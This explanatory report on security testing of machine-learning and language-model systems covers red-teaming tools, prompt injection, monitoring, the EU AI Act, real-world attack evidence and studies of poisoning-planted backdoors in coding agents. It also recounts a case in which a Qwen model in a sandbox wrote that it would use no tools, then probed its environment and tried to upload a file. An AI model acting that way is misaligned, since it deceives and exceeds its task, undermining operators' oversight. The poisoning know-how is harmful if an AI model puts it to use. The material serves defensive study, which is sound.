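The right query limit is less obvious. An applicant may get only one or two attempts at the company's own system, which suggests testing with very few queries. But the underlying model is public, so the applicant can download it and practise without limit. The company's version may behave somewhat differently because of its add-on, unless the add-on is public too. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 75.5% of participants said outsiders had no access to their model. If a company has adapted a public model, attackers can still use that public model as a good surrogate, even when the final version is private.

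### Testing the whole application

The finished application adds its own instructions, gives the model documents and may let it send emails or search a database. A model that was harmless on its own can do damage with those permissions. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned training data or model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code. If an agent has permission to run commands, a learned backdoor can affect the computer even when the model file contains no malicious code, so a clean file scan isn't enough to decide which permissions to grant.

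*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) names PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted frameworks for such tests. garak's probes include prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains instructions for it. This is a realistic threat to a system that reads strangers' CVs. An operator has to configure these tools, choose the tests and run them, usually from a command line, so the results depend on the operator's choices as well as the application's weaknesses.

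If the red team gets the application to email one applicant's details to another, the company can fix that case or remove the permission to send email. Removing the permission also protects against prompts the team didn't try. If the application needs the permission, a separate program can check each action before it runs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* recommends this for coding agents. The agent would submit a high-impact change with evidence that it meets the security rules, and a separate checker would verify the evidence before the change takes effect.

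### After deployment

Monitoring is the last chance to catch what the earlier checks missed, but a triggered backdoor in this system just looks like another recommendation. Suppose recruiters review a random 2% of the model's decisions. They have a 2% chance of seeing any one triggered application, and if attackers use the trigger 50 times, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

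The reviewer also has to notice that the recommendation is wrong and suspect something other than an ordinary error. If the trigger makes a case unusual, it helps to review unusual cases more often. Filters can block known attack patterns, but an unknown trigger won't be among them.

When monitoring finds a problem, going back to last month's version may not help, because a backdoor in the original download will be in every version. The company needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model, even if it is just the recruiters reading the applications. An update to the base model or the add-on is also a new file, so the company needs to repeat the earlier checks on it.

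### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The final report of the TrojAI program recommends a similar combination of measures. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to set up a dedicated AI red team, or use a certification body, to test models before deployment in critical systems. They also recommend careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering while the model runs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. These recommendations have no legal force and set no pass mark. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet the public data and models it relies on.

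Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. It does not specify which tests to use. The Act's explicit duty to conduct adversarial testing applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, although *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating the security of AI systems, describes such testing as a necessity under the Act.

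As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates may have changed since, so it is worth checking the current consolidated text of the Act.

The EU AI Act uses "robustness" differently from the research. In Article 15, it mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup system. The Act treats adversarial examples, poisoned data and poisoned pretrained models as cybersecurity issues and requires measures against them "where appropriate". A supplier could therefore truthfully call a system robust in the Act's sense after testing it with blurred scans and missing fields, without testing it against attacks.

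Even when "robust" clearly refers to attacks, it doesn't specify which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, how hard the tester must search or how many failures are acceptable. These choices can decide whether a model passes. One classifier in Croce and Hein's tests had a score that collapsed between 4/255 and 8/255, so with a 40% pass mark it would pass at the smaller size limit and fail at the larger one. Tools like Talluri's Auto-ART can match test results to articles of the Act, but this doesn't set the size limit or pass mark.

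Fixing those numbers in law would be difficult because a road-sign camera and a recruitment system have no common unit for the size of a change, and any attack named in 2024 might be obsolete by the time the duty applies. The Act instead tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and it requires suppliers to state in the instructions for use what level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. For the recruitment system, a supplier could usefully report that permitted edits changed the recommendation for 30 of 500 past applications (6%), and attach the list of edits and the search method. A buyer could then repeat the test or decide that the rate is too high.

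## Attacks seen in practice and what they cost

Phishing and spam are better evidence of what attackers do than a list of permitted edits to a CV, which is only a guess about what dishonest applicants would try. Companies face phishing and spam every day and can study the attacks that get through.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and seldom or never use the gradient attacks common in research papers and attack libraries. The team, which includes researchers from two universities, Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence, describes three cases from industry.

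### Fake pages, a spam filter and a contest

A cybersecurity company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a deep learning model that it was using to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, human experts had to check some 9,000 pages that the model couldn't classify with confidence. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers attributed most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers couldn't have predicted.

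They also looked at a small number of the remaining pages and published screenshots of 100 evasive ones. These pages used simple, decades-old tricks. For instance, if a page leaves out a company's logo, a detector that identifies brands by their logos has nothing to match. Such a page is an adversarial example if somebody altered it to mislead the detector, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had computed the alteration.

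Facebook's spam filter has four layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other methods. The upper layers stop attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Few messages reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The outcome for a message depends on several layers and doesn't come back immediately, so a spammer can't tell which layer stopped it and may not know that a model was involved.

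A robustness test of the last model alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose a spam message has a 20% chance of getting past each of four layers, independently of the others. It gets past all four 0.16% of the time. If the spammer finds a way to always fool the last model, the test would show a 100% attack success rate, but the message would still get through only 0.8% of the time.

The third case is the 2021 MLSEC contest, in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. Measured by number of queries, as is usual in research, the winners' attack was almost twice as efficient, but a criminal who needs results quickly might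 prefer the third-place team's.

Research papers rarely measure this kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, but it covered only expenses, and none counted the attacker's working time.

### Attacks that nobody records

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by computed adversarial examples. They don't treat this as proof that such attacks don't happen. A successful subtle attack may look like an ordinary error, and a victim who never notices it can't report it. They write that real attackers might compute gradients, but "we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods that could detect whether attackers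 do.

The phishing data has a more specific gap, because only pages that made the detector uncertain were sent to the experts. An attacker who stops as soon as the detector's answer changes will probably produce such a page, but the data omits pages that attackers kept altering until the detector was confident they were harmless.

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, fills part of this gap by studying phishing messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months. Every message had already got past all of the companies' security layers. To analyse the messages, the researchers had to build software that could overcome cloaking, which hides a fake page from automated visitors. If a detector never receives the real page, the attacker doesn't need to fool its model. However, the collection lacks the messages that also fooled the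 recipients.

*Phishing Kits Uncovered* (Gannon, 2025), an analysis from the email security company Cofense, reports that many evasion methods come built into the kits that criminals buy. One of the most common is to customise the content embedded in each email. An attacker who uses a kit doesn't need to know these methods, and may not know which filter a particular one is meant to defeat.

Some later papers repeat the claim about simple tactics without adding new observations. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), both about systems that look for break-ins in network traffic, cite Apruzzese and colleagues on what attackers do. The 2026 paper also makes a good argument, though without field evidence, that an intruder normally can't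 see the model and that such systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best, without computing a gradient. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, works in much the same way. A gradient attack in a test may therefore expose a weakness that a real attacker would find by trial and error, though usually with more attempts.

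### Crimes and demonstrations

Published examples of attacks on AI include both crimes and experiments. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks, labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. An exercise shows that researchers could carry out an attack, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the attack to do harm.

In one incident recorded in ATLAS, two people in China used manipulated photographs and a hijacked phone camera to get past a tax system's face recognition, and fraudulently collected about $77 million. Another incident, from 2016, is an early case of data poisoning. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay fed it offensive messages, it began to repeat them, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Neither attack required computing a small perturbation. ATLAS also includes exercises, such as PoisonGPT, in which a security company edited an open-weight model to give a false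 answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

Criminals have also attacked the software around models. *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to language models. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. This backdoor was ordinary program code rather than one learned by a model. Security companies have also found malicious model files on public hubs, although some looked like researchers' experiments. File scanners are meant for this type of attack.

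Demonstrations of learned backdoors are well documented. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* (slabb, October 2026) describes one by the security company ProjectDiscovery. For less than $50, the company planted a backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights and ran the model inside a coding agent. The agent behaved normally on every request until it received the trigger phrase, and then it stole credentials.

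None of these cases is a confirmed instance of a criminal or state planting a learned backdoor in a model people were using. That isn't strong evidence that none exist, because such backdoors are designed to go unnoticed and the available scanners can miss them. Confirming one would also require evidence that somebody planted it, which was the difficulty in a much-discussed case in October 2026.

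### The Qwen model that tried to upload a file

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes a test of a Qwen3.8 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. The model tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

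Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the task, from a Microsoft benchmark for AI security analysts, was to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. Instead, the model listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud service. The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet connection.

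Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model of that name had been downloaded more than three million times since its release in August, and that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts. (Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen, which gave it a commercial reason to publicise the problem.) At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once needs $n$ actions, where

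$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n = 0.95, \qquad n \approx 300{,}000.$$

A test of 1,000 actions would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

Cohere couldn't determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. Several facts count against a backdoor for stealing data. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule, so the prompt wasn't a reliable trigger. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the destination address didn't exist. A thief would presumably have set up somewhere to receive the data, although Le Recul notes that someone else could still claim the address. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers consulted by TechCrunch also thought a quirk of training was more likely than spying.

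Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published a follow-up, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), in which the model replayed the upload 64 times. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) explains that each replay started partway through the recorded command, after the test string but before the destination, and the model had to fill in the rest. The model produced 52 different host names across the 64 replays, some of them invalid, so no name can have appeared more than 13 times. A backdoor built to send data to one server should have produced that server's name far more often.

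In another Check Point experiment, which started earlier in the recording, swapping the order of two download programs in a check of the machine's tools changed how often the model then wrote a network command with one of them. This fits a confused agent continuing a familiar-looking sequence, but a planted behaviour could be just as sensitive to wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can activate a backdoor in some models but not in others.

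As Wes points out, both experiments began after the model had started to use a tool. They show what it tends to do from that point, but not how often or why a new task leads it there. Other groups' tests in the following weeks also suggested that the behavior was left over from training. But such tests can't establish what the developers intended, for the same reason they can't reliably distinguish a natural trojan from a planted one.

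Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim of an attempted unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and advises against giving the model broad freedom to act until someone investigates further. A company can follow that advice without establishing intent. For example, if an agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files, blocking uploads protects the company whether the cause is espionage or leftover training data.

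### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planting a backdoor through public training data depends on the share of documents that are poisoned or on their number. The attack would be much harder if it required a fixed share, because developers train larger models on more text and the attacker would have to poison more documents.

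Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all the largest ones, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest were smaller models trained on half or twice that amount per weight. The largest models each received about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

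The backdoor's effect was measured by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. An increase of more than 50 indicated noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't produce a working backdoor.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text of the largest models. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest models would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution of the poison by more clean text.

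The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, and when the fine-tuning data was poisoned instead. In the fine-tuning tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

The finding has several limits:

- A model that produces gibberish on command can disrupt a service, but a thief has little use for it. A backdoor with a more complicated purpose may need more documents.
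- The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models. The trend was flat over the range tested, but that doesn't guarantee that it stays flat.
- Developers train a model further before they release it. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison.
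- The researchers put the documents into the training set themselves. An outsider would have to publish them where a developer will collect them, and they would have to survive the developer's filtering and removal of duplicates.

More recently, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) addressed the first and third of these. Zhang trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then turned them into coding agents with clean data. The backdoor survived and made the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, it worked about 92% of the time in the largest model. That is roughly 600 times the share in Souly's largest models, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for this kind of backdoor. Some attacks still succeeded when Zhang reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005%, and success increased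 with model size.

Souly and colleagues rely on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, for evidence that outsiders can get poisoned data into a training set. The paper estimated that $60 would have been enough in 2022 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images on this public list. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it depended on web addresses that were for sale at the time. A developer who filters images or checks them against an earlier copy would also raise the price.

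### What makes a real attack difficult

A robust accuracy or a success rate leaves out most of what a real attacker has to pay for. The difficulty has at least six components, and tests tend to make assumptions about each:

| Component | Common assumption in tests | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker has the whole model, or can send it inputs directly | Facebook's spammers have to get past other layers first, but anyone can download an open-weight model |
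| Knowledge | The attacker knows the task and often the defence | Some attackers don't know that a model is involved |
| Queries | Hundreds or thousands, each with an immediate answer | The 2021 contest took 320 to 608 for two leading teams; Facebook's upper layers block mass probing |
| Money | Nobody counts it | Under $50 for ProjectDiscovery's backdoor |
| Skill | An expert chooses and adjusts the attack | Phishers use old tricks and bought kits |
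| Risk of discovery | None | Failed attempts can lead to a blocked account or an investigation |

Attackers can make up for having less of one component by using more of another. An attacker without access to a private model can sometimes use a surrogate, replacing queries with computing time and knowledge, as the experiments on commercial vision services showed. Someone with little skill can buy a kit. A test that changes only one component, such as the number of queries, can therefore overestimate how much a defence would hinder attackers.

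The amounts are surprisingly small, but they don't cover the whole attack. ProjectDiscovery's $50 doesn't include the cost of setting up a convincing account on a model hub, or of the months it might take before a worthwhile victim downloads the model and happens to use it with the right permissions. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who makes a similar point about evasion. In this practitioner's view, the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark a defender could recognise, rather than the optimisation.

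AI systems are lowering the skill needed for attacks. Agents can already break some published defences, and Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) reports that AI now runs intrusions and builds malware on its own.

Whether an attacker bothers with a sophisticated method also depends on what there is to gain. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $G$ the gain, $C$ the cost in money and working time, $r$ the chance of discovery and $L$ the loss if that happens. The expected profit is then

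$$pG - C - rL.$$

Suppose a computed attack works 90% of the time and costs $5,000 in expert work, while a simple trick works 30% of the time and costs $100. Ignoring the risk of discovery, an attacker with a target worth $5,000 would gain $1,400 on average from the trick and lose $500 on the computed attack. With a target worth $50,000, the average gain would be $14,900 from the trick and $40,000 from the computed attack.

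The phishing and spam evidence comes mostly from the cheap end of this range, where criminals attack many people for a small gain from each. It gives good reason to expect simple tactics there. We can infer much less from it about a state that wants to get past one particular system, because a state may have a large budget and no interest in profit. If a company blocks the simple tricks, their value of $p$ falls and the computed attack becomes more attractive to all attackers.

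The risk of discovery grows with every query. If a defender has a 0.5% chance of noticing any one attempt, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is

$$1 - 0.995^{320} \approx 80\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.995^{608} \approx 95\%$$

for the two query counts in the 2021 contest. The contestants could ignore this because nobody was going to arrest them. A criminal who practises on a downloaded model can ignore it too, until the first attempt on the real system.

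A poisoning attack can be discovered before it takes effect, because the attacker may have to leave the poisoned documents in public for months before anyone trains on them. A researcher who finds 250 pages with the same odd phrase followed by nonsense can warn developers. But the attacker doesn't have to touch the victim's system during that time, and once the model is in use, a single prompt may be enough to trigger the backdoor.
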